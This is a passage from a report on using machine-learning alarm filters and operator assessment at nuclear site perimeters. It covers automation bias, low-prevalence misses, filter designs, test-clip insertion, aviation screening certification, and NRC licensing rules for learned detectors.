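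*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a second trial, in which 100 screeners looked for bombs hidden inside electronic devices. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms. Screeners dismissed 42% of the genuine alarms when the device lay in a tray and 54% when it was inside a bag. Of the bombs the software had not flagged, they missed 60% in trays and 82% in bags. Screeners and software together therefore found about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, although the software alone had flagged 75%.

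These screeners knew that real bombs would appear and saw several within the hour. An alarm station operator with 40 harmless alarms a day sees 14,600 a year and may never see a real intruder, so operators could distrust the machine more than the screeners did. But a person walking across cleared ground is usually easier to recognise than a bomb inside a laptop. Distrust was lower in the 2022 trial when the pictures were easier, which suggests that a sharper camera may help as much as telling operators to be vigilant.

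Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports search every flagged bag by hand, whatever the screener thinks of the image. A nuclear site could similarly send a guard to check whenever the software reports a person. Two such alarms a day, at ten minutes per trip, would take 20 minutes of guard time a day, but the practice would become impractical if the software often misclassified deer as people.

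### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an operator to agree with a wrong label or to overlook an intruder because the machine raised no alarm.

The largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct; 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

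Other studies found much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people first identified an object themselves and then saw an AI system's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. The cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice, so their scepticism did not make them better at judging when to trust the machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

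Some of the disagreement probably arises because the machine's output is harder to check in some tasks than in others. A radiologist cannot easily verify a cancer rating, but an operator can often see whether a clip shows a person. The risk at a fence should therefore be greatest for distant, crawling or partly hidden intruders, whom the software is also most likely to miss.

A marker in the wrong place can also draw attention away from a real threat. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 screeners with software that sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that also held a gun or knife. Screeners who saw such frames detected knives about 8 percentage points less often. On a fence camera, a box around a fox might similarly distract an operator from a person at the edge of the picture.

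The same trial is also evidence against general complacency. Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the software flagged only 75%. Even if they confirmed every flagged bomb, they must have found at least 60% of the unflagged ones. Unlike the bombs used in 2022, these were not built into electronic devices, which may explain much of the difference.

### Missing what almost never appears

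People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an unreliable machine. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory experiment, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects does not reliably fall. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average shift in how much evidence people demanded was large, but it may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. Few of the studies used targets as rare as 1 in 100.

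Sandia tested much rarer targets. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Woo and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which 58 people searched for a perfect letter T among similar shapes in 1,000 pictures. In one group, only the last picture contained a T, and one of 14 people found it. Nobody found the last T in the group that had seen a target in every tenth picture. Even when half the pictures contained a T, people found only about half of the Ts. The letters were hard to find at any frequency tested, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of rarity alone.

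A later Sandia experiment, reported in *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021), used simulated video of attacks on an alarmed perimeter. The team wanted security professionals but could recruit only 12 people from Sandia's general staff, and concluded that the videos were too easy. The participants still leaned toward "no threat" when attacks were rare. This experiment is the closest of the group to alarm station work, but it is too small to provide a figure for a vulnerability assessment.

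Real alarms remain rare even after a filter removes most of the harmless ones. If a site has 40 harmless alarms a day and one intrusion in 30 years, about one alarm in 438,000 is real. Removing 95% of the harmless alarms raises that to about one in 22,000, which is still far rarer than in any of these experiments. The operator has more time for each alarm, but a real intruder still seems unlikely.

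### How good the filter has to be

As in the earlier example, a site with a filter has to multiply the probabilities of sensing and correct assessment by the share of real alarms that the filter passes. Suppose the sensors respond to 95% of intruders and a heavy alarm load has cut correct assessment to 80%. Without a filter, the site detects 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of intruders. If a filter passes 98% of real alarms and the lighter load restores correct assessment to 95%, the site detects 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 88%.

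The sensors are the same in both cases, so the filter helps only as long as

share of real alarms passed × assessment with the filter > assessment without it

If assessment does recover to 95%, the gain is lost if the filter passes less than about 84% of real alarms (0.80 ÷ 0.95). If the filter passes 98% of them, the gain is lost if assessment is below about 82% (0.80 ÷ 0.98). Both weaknesses can also occur together, as the table of detection rates shows.

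| Real alarms that the filter passes | Assessment 95% | Assessment 90% | Assessment 85% | Assessment 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 74% |
| 90% | 81% | 77% | 73% | 68% |
| 84% | 76% | 72% | 68% | 64% |

A filter that passes 90% of real alarms and an operator who judges 85% of those correctly together leave the site worse off than it was without the filter, even though each may seem acceptable alone.

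The gain also depends on how overloaded the operators were before the filter was installed. If they already judged 93% of real alarms correctly, the same good filter would leave detection at 88%, and the only benefit would be convenience. A vendor can measure the filter's pass rate, but only the site can measure how well its operators assess alarms before and after installation. If the site staged 16 intrusions and operators judged all of them correctly, it would have 95% confidence that assessment is above the break-even value of 82%. Showing that assessment is above the hoped-for 95% would take 59 staged intrusions, again all judged correctly.

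### Why a quiet screen proves little

When an operator wrongly dismisses an alarm, the console keeps a record of the time, the zone, the clip and the operator's decision, so a supervisor can find the mistake later. If a filter deletes a real alarm, the operator never makes a decision and the alarm log has no entry to review, although the intruder may leave traces elsewhere, such as a cut fence.

Managers may then take the low number of alarms as proof that the filter works. They can easily see the count of nuisance alarms, but that count also falls when the filter becomes too strict. Similarly, each uneventful shift gives operators another reason to trust the filter without testing it.

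A total failure of the filter is easier to notice than a partial one. If two harmless alarms a day normally get through, the chance of none in three days is about 0.25%, so an unusually long silence should prompt a check. But a filter that has started to classify crawling people as animals can keep passing the usual two alarms a day, and only a test with a person known to be in the zone will reveal that fault.

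The filter should therefore store every suppressed alarm with its video, its score and the software version, and someone has to look at the recordings.

### Suppressing, ranking or labelling alarms

The software can move an alarm down the list or show it with a label such as "probably animal" instead of deleting it. Suppose a windy night brings 40 alarms an hour, the software classifies 38 of them as harmless, and each takes the operator 45 seconds.

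| Design | Operator's work per hour | What happens if the software misjudges an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | 1.5 minutes | No operator sees the alarm |
| Suppress, but review a random 10% | About 4.5 minutes | A one in ten chance that someone sees it, perhaps too late |
| Rank | 30 minutes | The operator sees it after the more suspicious alarms |
| Label | 30 minutes, less if labels speed up decisions | The operator sees it at once, with a misleading label |

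*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of security inspectors with those of a detection model on 8,627 images that both should have rejected. The model wrongly cleared 339 that the inspectors caught, and caught 840 that they wrongly cleared. It missed fewer threats overall than the inspectors did, but wrongly rejected far more harmless images. If the model had suppressed the images it cleared, so that inspectors never saw them, those 339 threats would have gone through.

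Labelling keeps this second check, although automation bias weakens it. Suppose the software labels 98% of real intruders correctly, and operators judge 95% of those correctly but only 20% of the mislabelled ones, the same rate as the inexperienced radiologists. The probability of correct assessment is then 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20, or 93.5%, and the probability of detection is about 89%. That is slightly better than suppression, even though these operators miss most labelling errors. However, labelling does not reduce the number of alarms. If operators are still so overloaded that they judge only 80% of correctly labelled intruders correctly, the probability of detection falls to about 75%, a little worse than with no software.

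Workload should therefore determine whether the machine labels, ranks or suppresses alarms. At 40 alarms a day, the operator needs half an hour to examine all of them, so labels are enough and the site has little reason to suppress any. Where storms bring more alarms than the operators can handle, ranking puts the most likely intruders first, and a limit on waiting time keeps a wrongly ranked alarm from going unexamined for too long. Bandlow and colleagues' model takes alarms in order of arrival, so it cannot show how much ranking would help. Suppression is the last resort, for alarms that nobody would have time to examine anyway.

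The console should also make it easy to disagree with the machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If an operator can accept "animal" with one click but has to fill in three menus to report a person, the design encourages the more dangerous error of dismissing a person as an animal.

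A button to reopen the previous alarm is another cheap improvement. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response, because some misses came from answering too quickly. The button will not help an operator who never noticed the intruder.

### Confidence scores and deciding first

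Operators can easily misread a confidence score. Suppose the software wrongly labels 5% of the 14,600 harmless alarms a year as people. Operators will see 730 false "person" alarms a year, perhaps each marked "95% confident", and almost certainly no real ones. They will learn that the score means little. A high score on "animal" is more dangerous, because a busy operator may take it as a reason to stop looking.

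An AI's explanations for its alarms can also mislead operators. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. This suggests that an alarm console should show facts the operator can check against the clip, such as the object's path, speed and size. A site that wants scores could rank alarms by score without showing the scores to operators.

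*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they decide before they see its recommendation. An alarm console could play the clip without boxes or labels, record the operator's answer and then show the software's. If either the operator or the software detected a person, a guard would go out or a second operator would check the clip. With 40 alarms a day and disagreement on 5% of them, a second operator would check two clips a day. Playing the clip unmarked would also avoid the misplaced frames that distracted the airport screeners.

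This order adds delay when the software is right about an intruder. A reasonable compromise is to show "person" labels immediately and hold back "harmless" labels until the operator has answered. Operators could then take a missing label as a clue that the alarm is harmless, so some harmless alarms should arrive with no label at all.

Telling operators that the software makes mistakes takes little effort but is not enough. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted patterns with an aid that was wrong about one kind of pattern. On that kind, they made errors 32% of the time after a warning and 35% without one, compared with 4% for people who had no aid. The warning made a larger difference in the second phase, when the error rate was 15% with it and 24% without it.

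### Sampling and inserted test events

Reviewing a random sample of suppressed alarms shows what the filter removes. If reviewers find no people in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of suppressed alarms involve a person. The review takes less than four hours at 45 seconds per alarm.

A filter could suppress every alarm caused by a person crossing the fence and still pass this review, because people cause so few of the alarms. To measure what share of these alarms the filter suppresses, the site needs known crossings. It takes 149 in a row without a suppression to support the claim that the filter lets through at least 98% of them. Sampling is still useful for finding unexpected faults, especially if reviewers also look at every suppressed alarm that scored close to the threshold or came from two sensors at once.

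Inserted test events influence what the operator expects. The software adds a recorded clip of a staged intrusion to the alarm queue and reveals that it was a test after the operator responds. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with students searching for letters. In an experiment with 32 students, inserting test targets raised the detection rate for the other targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms.

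The effect depended on which targets the researchers inserted. In another of their experiments, which used two kinds of target, students did no better on a kind that never appeared among the tests. A site that inserts only clips of people walking should not expect its operators to get better at noticing someone crawling. The site needs a library of clips with varied postures, clothes and weather, and new clips often enough that operators don't recognise them.

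The students also saw many more targets than operators at any alarm station would. Inserted tests made up a quarter of the pictures, and a fifth of the other pictures contained a target. To match the share of tests, a site with 40 alarms a day would have to insert about 13 clips, which would take operators ten minutes. It is unknown whether two or three clips a day would help, but even those would measure how well operators assess real intrusions, a figure required for the filter calculation.

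Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with a stronger bias against reporting rare targets, probably because it keeps confirming that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit of their tests less to the feedback than to targets seeming more common. The console should therefore show operators the result of each test, but not give feedback every time they correctly dismiss a nuisance alarm.

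Some of the clips should carry a wrong label, to measure automation bias. If operators recognise 19 of 20 unlabelled intruders but only 12 of 20 labelled "animal", the wrong label is making them miss intruders. A clip inserted after the filter tests only the operator, so the site also needs real people to cross the fence to test the whole chain.

Inserted clips create a security problem because they are an approved way to put false footage on the operator's screen. The display software should insert them, so that nobody needs permission to alter the camera's stream. It should take the clips from a signed library and log each one. Operators must treat every alarm as real until the console shows that it was a test. If a real alarm arrives during a test, the console should end the test immediately.

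### Practising with the filter off

Operators who rarely judge raw alarms may struggle when the filter fails. Regular practice without the filter maintains their skill and lets managers check whether assessment is better with it on. The exercises that Baweja and colleagues recommend for observing staff serve the same purpose. At a site with 40 alarms a day, a monthly shift with the filter off would add only a few minutes to each operator's work.

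Some sites cannot switch the filter off. In Sandia's 28-hour desert test, the radar and video together produced nearly 159,000 nuisance alarms before fusion, or about 5,700 an hour. At 45 seconds per alarm, keeping up would take 71 operators. A site with sensors set this sensitively depends completely on the software, so its operators need a fallback other than switching it off, such as less sensitive settings or a separate microwave line.

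The site has to measure beforehand how well it detects intruders in that fallback mode, because less sensitive sensors will miss more of them. It can then train operators on recorded alarms from the fallback sensors and rehearse the changeover with the extra guards who will cover the fence. A good time to rehearse is a planned software update, when the filter would be out of service anyway.

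## What aviation's certification of automatic screening offers as a model

A plant that buys a learned filter or camera has to judge largely on its own whether the product is good enough, whereas airports can rely on government laboratories. The United States published a certification standard for explosive detection machines in 1992 and certified the first machine in 1994, according to Hallowell (2008). The European Union now lets approved software determine whether a screener looks at a bag.

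### How scanners recognise a threat

Newer baggage scanners use computed tomography to build a three-dimensional map of a bag's contents from X-rays taken at many angles. Software divides the map into objects and estimates each one's density, mass and effective atomic number, which depends on the elements in the object. The software raises an alarm if a large enough object falls within the known range of densities and effective atomic numbers for an explosive. Government laboratories determine these ranges by preparing and scanning samples, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report from the US Congress's audit office.

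This method does not work for knives, because a knife and a drinking flask may be made of the same steel. Software has to recognise weapons mainly by shape, and developers train it on labelled scans, much as they train camera software to recognise people.

Body scanners use millimetre waves, which pass through clothing and reflect off skin and hidden objects. Officers used to study the images, but by June 2013 software was doing this at all US airports, mainly to protect passengers' privacy. The software marks anything unusual on a generic outline of a body, and an officer pats down that spot. In laboratory tests it raised more false alarms than the officers had, according to GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014).

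### From a secret standard to an approved version

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at US airports, writes a classified detection standard for each type of machine. The standard specifies the threats, the smallest amount of each explosive that the machine must detect, the required probability of detection and the highest acceptable false alarm rate. If the TSA published the standard, an adversary would learn how much explosive the machine might miss.

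A government laboratory in New Jersey then tests the manufacturer's machine against the standard. A second facility checks reliability and maintenance, and selected airports try the machine in daily use before the TSA buys it in quantity. Developing, testing and installing a new technology took two to seven years in the cases GAO examined. In August 2019 the machines at airports still met only standards approved in 2012 or earlier.

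Field trials can also go wrong. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) found that the TSA had not followed key design and evaluation practices when it tried out a parcel scanner, so the trial could not establish that the scanner met detection requirements.

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), a body of 44 states, coordinates shared laboratory tests, and each state decides whether to approve the equipment. ECAC (2025) describes a full test that begins with a reduced version, to find out whether the rest is worth the expense. A manufacturer whose machine fails this stage may change it once and try again. The main test measures performance against the confidential standard, and further tests explore how the machine might perform in an airport.

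The manufacturer trains the laboratory's staff but may not attend the test. Afterwards the laboratory explains the results orally, using codes for the threats, and the closing letter to the manufacturer states only whether the machine passed or failed. Governments receive the full reports on machines that pass.

Each result applies to one exact configuration. For example, the public list in ECAC (2026) gives the version number of the detection software from SeeTrue, an outside developer, along with two scanner models and the part numbers of three approved trays, which are listed because a tray could affect detection.

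New detection software needs a new test, but the laboratory can run it on raw data recorded during an earlier full test of the same hardware, without putting explosives through the scanner again. Changes that should not affect detection, such as a new computer, get a lighter review. ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)*, a letter about a modified scanner, reports that the German test centre has reviewed evidence supplied by the manufacturer.

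### Bags that no screener sees

Software that detects prohibited items is the closest aviation equivalent to a learned alarm filter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires either a screener or this software to examine each image from an explosive detection scanner. If the software raises no alarm, nobody has to look at the bag. This is the suppression design that carries the most risk in an alarm station, and the EU allows it only with software that has met a government standard.

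The regulation provides for three standards and leaves their details to a separate decision. By 28 July 2026, ECAC listed software from only two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both at Standard 1. The Smiths approval covers screening in which staff view images only after an alarm, according to *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026). In the United States, Smiths' software met the TSA's strictest explosive detection standard for checkpoints in August, according to *Smiths Detection CT software achieves TSA Level 2AB certification* (Pack, 2026). By February 2024, the TSA had demonstrated alarm-only viewing, which TSA (2024) describes as a concept, and algorithms from several companies at its test facility.

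SeeTrue's software runs on other companies' scanners. Regulators worry that outside software could make a scanner perform worse, or that a change to the scanner could stop the software from working. An industry representative quoted in Defense Daily concludes that one party has to be responsible for the combination. ECAC tested SeeTrue's software with the scanner manufacturer's consent and support.

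### Certified machines that no longer meet the standard

Certification shows how a machine performed before the government bought it. In 2015 and 2016 the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, retested a sample of explosive trace detectors and bottle scanners from airports. Some no longer met the requirements, and one trace detector had a probability of detection far below the required level. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance. Staff calibrate the machines regularly, but calibration shows only that a machine responds to a known test object.

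The TSA now plans to review each type of machine every two to three years. It cannot use live explosives in airports, so it measures parts of the detection process, such as image quality. An image test can reveal a worn-out scanner but not a fault in the software that interprets the image. As of February 2026, auditors had not yet seen enough evidence that these tests work for body scanners and computed tomography machines, according to the updated web page for GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019).

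There is also little public information on false alarms. Before the TSA adopted automatic body scanner software, one of its officials said an early version at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had a false and nuisance alarm rate of 70% to 80%, Defense Daily reported. Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* quotes a TSA official as saying that a later algorithm halved the American rate, but the article's public part does not give the rate. Laboratory tests found more false alarms for overweight passengers and people wearing turbans or wigs. GAO advised the TSA to collect data on false alarms at airports, but GAO (2014) lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

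### Separating machine errors from screener errors

In covert tests, investigators try to carry mock weapons or explosives through a checkpoint. In 2017 they succeeded about 80% of the time, according to an ABC News source cited in Fortune (2017). The failures involved screeners, equipment or procedures, but the public account gives no breakdown by cause.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. As at a fence, the share of threats stopped is the machine's success rate multiplied by the person's. If a checkpoint with a body scanner stops 20% of threats, the scanner might detect 95% of all threats and the officers find 21% of those, in which case better training would help most. Or the scanner might detect only 25% and the officers find 80% of those, and then a better scanner would help most.

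An 80% failure rate in covert tests does not prove that certification was wrong. Covert testers hide objects skilfully, but the laboratory's certification tests of body scanners included neither such concealment nor the officer's response. Even in routine screening, a pat-down that finds nothing is ambiguous, because the scanner may have raised a false alarm or the officer may have missed something.

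Testers can resolve much of this uncertainty by recording the machine's output and the officer's action in every test. GAO has advised the Federal Protective Service, which protects US government buildings, to identify a specific cause for each covert test failure. A nuclear site should do the same for tests at its gates and fences.

It should also record how many tests each team runs and how hard they are. Almost half of the US airports with body scanners reported no results from checkpoint drills on those machines over two years. TSA headquarters tracked only the pass rate, which managers could raise by running a few easy drills.

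### Artificial threats in real luggage

Threat image projection is the airport version of the test clips proposed earlier for the alarm station. During a screener's normal work, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener clears the bag, the console shows the picture they missed.

Conventional X-ray images suit this method because overlapping objects combine in a predictable way. At each point in the picture,

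X-rays that get through both ≈ share that gets through the bag × share that gets through the threat

If the bag lets 50% of the X-rays through at a given point and a knife lets 20% through, the software draws that point as if 10% got through. Adding a person to a fence camera's picture is harder, because the figure has to match the light, cast a shadow and disappear behind posts. Inserting whole recorded clips avoids that problem.

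Like those clips, the added threats test only the person at the screen. Where screeners see only bags that caused an alarm, the artificial threat has to come with an artificial alarm. The test then measures how well screeners judge alarms, but not whether they could find a weapon that the software missed.

The method also needs a steady flow of bags. Suppose the software adds a threat to one bag in 50. An airport screener who views 1,000 bags a shift gets 20 tests. If 1,200 staff at the example nuclear site each bring in one bag a day, six screeners would share 24 tests a day, and each would need five working weeks to complete 100. A nuclear site could insert threats more often, but screeners might then expect them and become more alert than usual.

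### Which parts of a nuclear site resemble an airport

| Condition that helps aviation | Entry search at a nuclear site | Perimeter video |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometry and short range | Much the same | Distance, angle and background vary by site |
| Listed threats | Mostly the same weapons and explosives | People in any posture, clothing and weather |
| Many identical machines | Can use airport models | Each camera has its own scene |
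| One laboratory result applies widely | Yes, if the configuration matches | Only as a first check |

Entry searches are the part of nuclear security most like airport screening. A plant can choose a bag scanner from a public aviation list and check that its software version, trays and operating procedure match those used in certification. But the TSA sets the minimum amounts of explosive a scanner must detect according to the danger to an aircraft. A nuclear site has different targets to protect, so someone with access to both the aviation standard and the site's design basis threat should check that those minimums are low enough. Aviation certification also does not cover exit searches for stolen nuclear material, which need radiation detectors.

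Aviation's certification model fits perimeter video least well. If a different tray can affect a scanner's approval, snow, long grass or a new building could certainly affect a camera's. A laboratory can reject software that fails to recognise crawling people under good conditions, but it cannot certify that the software will work at a fence where it has not been tested. The NRC's guide already names the movements that a perimeter sensor should detect, which makes the threat list less of an obstacle, but it does not list every combination of movement, clothing and weather.

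A central laboratory could still keep a secret set of recorded crossings from several sites and run each vendor's software on it. Small plants would not have to build their own collections, and vendors could not train on the test data. The US aviation laboratory is considering a shared platform for scan data to help outside developers train and test algorithms, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DHS explores cloud data platform for open architecture security screening systems*. Access to nuclear footage would need to be stricter, because the footage can reveal camera positions and blind spots.

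The laboratory would have to limit repeat attempts. A detector that senses 90% of intruders has only the 4% chance calculated earlier of passing a 30-crossing test, but if a vendor submitted ten versions of it and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 35%. Testing every version on the same recordings would partly link the results and lower that figure, but repeated feedback could help the vendor tune the software to the test. ECAC's limit of one change after a failed first stage is a sensible precedent. The laboratory should also replace some of its recordings regularly.

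Strict version control would transfer easily. The American laboratory keeps a reference version of every machine in use, according to Baum (2012). A nuclear laboratory could likewise keep a reference version of each approved detector, with its camera and settings, and compare any suspect installation with it. Because Sandia's fusion software combines products from several companies, one party also needs to be responsible for the whole system after any supplier changes its part.

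Nuclear sites would need more detailed results than the pass or fail that aviation manufacturers receive. A vulnerability assessment requires a probability of sensing for each important condition, with its confidence bound, so cleared staff at the plant should see those figures. Secrecy rules must still allow the people who have to fix a weakness to learn of it. After covert tests of US checkpoints in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The TSA had still not formally responded to the audit nearly five months after its release.

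Cost is harder to solve. The TSA planned to install 883 computed tomography scanners at checkpoints by 2026. A hypothetical $1 million certification programme would add about $1,100 to the price of each scanner, but if spread over 20 nuclear perimeters it would add $50,000 to each, before any tests at the site. Several countries could share a laboratory, as ECAC's members share theirs, but they would have to agree on what each may know about the threats the others face.

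Nuclear sites have one advantage over airports in testing their detection systems. A plant can send a person across its perimeter on any day of the year, whereas an airport cannot bring live explosives to a checkpoint to find out whether a scanner still detects them. A central certificate could therefore narrow the choice of products, and each plant could then run the final test by sending people across its own perimeter.

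## Getting a learned component accepted by the nuclear regulator

The NRC approves each plant's security plans and accepts a learned component as part of them. The plant's operator, or licensee, has to show that the protection system still meets the rules with the component in place. The NRC has no scheme for approving perimeter cameras or fusion software once for use at many plants, as aviation authorities can do with airport scanners.

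### What an existing American reactor has to show

All large commercial reactors in the United States follow section 73.55 of the federal regulations, according to Horowitz. The section, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), requires a plant to be able at all times to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise threats up to the design basis threat. It does not mention machine learning, so a learned component has to meet the same requirements as the equipment it replaces. A plant's security plans must also account for conditions at the site, so a vendor's results from elsewhere are not enough.

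For cameras and fusion software, the most important clause concerns the isolation zone, the clear ground beside the perimeter barrier. The zone must be large enough for staff to observe people on either side of the barrier. Its sensors must detect an attempt to cross the barrier before the intruder gets across. If an intruder can climb the fence in four seconds, a detector that takes five to raise the alarm fails this requirement, however accurate it is. The zone's cameras must provide live and recorded video from before and after each alarm.

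The clause does not specify how to count a filter that suppresses alarms before they reach the operator. The sensible reading is that the filter is part of the detection equipment, so every real alarm it removes counts as a failure to detect.

Other clauses require the plant to confirm each person's identity before granting access to the protected area. The plant must also run an insider mitigation programme that draws on background checks, drug and alcohol testing, cyber security and physical protection. Software that flags unusual behaviour could support that programme but not replace any of those four parts.

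The NRC approves the security plans in advance, but it sees the detailed procedures for carrying them out only if it inspects them. A licensee therefore has to decide where to record the model version and alarm threshold. If they are in the plan, every update changes an approved document, but if they are in the procedures, the NRC may not learn of an update until an inspection. A licensee could reasonably put the promised performance and operating limits in the plan, and the version and threshold in the procedures.

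### The 2026 rule for newer licences

Since March 2026, applicants for new reactors have had another licensing route, Part 53. They can choose between section 73.55 and the new section 73.100, which specifies results and lets the plant decide the fence layout. eCFR's *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) requires the plant to detect attempted and actual unauthorised access to areas with important safety or security equipment, and to determine the cause in time, but does not require an isolation zone.

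A plant can avoid most of section 73.100 if its developer shows that, even without active measures such as detection or armed response, no attack within the design basis threat could cause a radioactive release above set dose limits. The developer cannot use a learned detector to qualify, because detection is an active measure.

The other plants must test their equipment at intervals "necessary and sufficient" to meet the requirements, and keep the technical basis for their claims. People who neither manage nor carry out the security programme must review it. If equipment degrades or fails, the plant must provide protection equivalent to what it had before. This last duty could be the hardest to meet for a camera that fails to detect people in fog, because the site has to notice that performance has dropped and have an equally good substitute ready.

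Applicants also have less freedom than the rule's wording suggests. Horowitz notes that Regulatory Guide 5.97, the NRC's guide for Part 53 plants, refers to Regulatory Guide 5.44, the perimeter guide with the 90% detection goal.

### How the perimeter guide treats novel systems

The draft fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 5.44 has minimum specifications for six types of sensor: microwave links, electric field wires, buried cables, infrared beams, taut wires and fibre optics. Video analytics, lidar and fusion software would come under a short clause on "other" systems. Under this clause, which Horowitz quotes, systems still in development could become acceptable, but the licensee and a qualified independent body would have to test them before the NRC considers them. A developer must therefore pay for the tests without knowing whether the NRC will accept the system.

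Other parts of the draft guide are more helpful. NRC staff would accept a sensor that falls short on its own if a second sensor compensates by using a different sensing method. A camera and a radar could qualify together, but two cameras running the same model should not. Licensees may also use test methods outside the guide's two schedules if they document them fully and the NRC approves. They could then propose tests stratified by weather and posture, or replays of recorded crossings after an update.

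As of early December 2026, the NRC does not seem to have issued the fourth revision. In April, Horowitz still called it "forthcoming", and it was not among the draft guides that the NRC released with a major security proposal in June. For now, applicants have to work from the 1997 guide. The draft shows what the staff were thinking in 2023, but it is not an official position.

### Sandia's regulatory report on Deliberate Motion Analytics

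Sandia has prepared a topical report on Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), its fusion software. The NRC can review a topical report once, and later applicants can cite it. Horowitz's slides summarise how DMA fits section 73.55 and where a plant would need an exemption from a requirement or an alternative measure that gives equivalent protection.

| Requirement in section 73.55 | If DMA replaces the traditional perimeter |
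|---|---|
| Isolation zone | Exemption needed if the plant removes the zone |
| Barriers that limit entry and channel people to the gates | A single fence could do this |
| Vehicle barrier | Still required; the plant must show how it will detect tampering |
| Access portals at or outside the barrier | Met with a single fence; exemption and alternative needed with none |
| Bullet-resisting post for the last access check | Met with a single fence and DMA |
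| Identity checks and searches before entry | The plant must justify its method and show how it will detect unauthorised entry |
| Escorts for visitors | Alternative needed |

Keeping one fence therefore avoids most of the difficulties, and Sandia's design for a small reactor keeps its outer fence. The main remaining obstacle is the isolation zone rule. It requires clear ground beside the barrier but does not mention a second fence, so a plant with a clear, monitored strip on both sides of a single fence may not need an exemption from that rule either. An applicant should settle this with the NRC before building anything.

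Horowitz concludes that DMA could perform the required detection and assessment with some exemptions or alternatives, provided that the plant also shows that DMA is installed, maintained and performing properly. The conclusion covers only the basic configuration, without water intakes. Horowitz does not report NRC approval. The topical report relies on existing test data, so a plant that cites it will still have to test the rewritten program at its own fence.

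### Why 100-metre segments matter to an all-round system

Sandia designed DMA to watch in all directions at once, but the guide recommends dividing the perimeter into separately alarmed segments of no more than 100 metres. Horowitz thinks this limit, though not a legal requirement, is highly likely to affect whether the NRC accepts DMA.

Segments show operators where to look and guards where to go. They also determine how a plant scores its alarms. A system that raises five nuisance alarms a day around the fence of Sandia's simulated reactor would fail the goal of one a day per segment if the whole fence counted as one segment. It would meet the goal if the fence had 20 segments and none of them got more than one alarm a day.

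Detection tests depend on segments too. Suppose a detector senses 99% of intruders in 19 segments but only 50% in the last, where a dip in the ground hides them. Its average is about 96.6%. If testers make 30 crossings at random points around the whole fence, the chance that all 30 raise an alarm is

0.9655^30 ≈ 0.35

The system would therefore have about a one-in-three chance of passing with a serious gap in its coverage. If testers made 30 crossings in the weak segment, the chance of a perfect score would be about one in a billion.

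Software can solve much of this problem by dividing the map into virtual segments and assigning each alarm to one of them. The plant can then test and score each segment separately. But the draft guide gives another reason for physical segments, which is that staff can repair one part of the system while the rest keeps working. Virtual segments don't allow this if they all depend on one central radar.

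### Replacing fixed rules with performance tests

In June, NRC (2026) proposed replacing many fixed requirements in section 73.55 with performance criteria. The proposal would remove the requirements for an isolation zone, a minimum light level of 0.2 foot-candles (about 2 lux) and at least ten armed responders. Plants would still have to detect, assess and stop intruders, and could keep their present arrangements. Applicants using the older licensing routes could also choose to follow section 73.100.

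At the start of September, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The rule was apparently still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order. A plant applying now should prepare for both the current rule and the proposed one.

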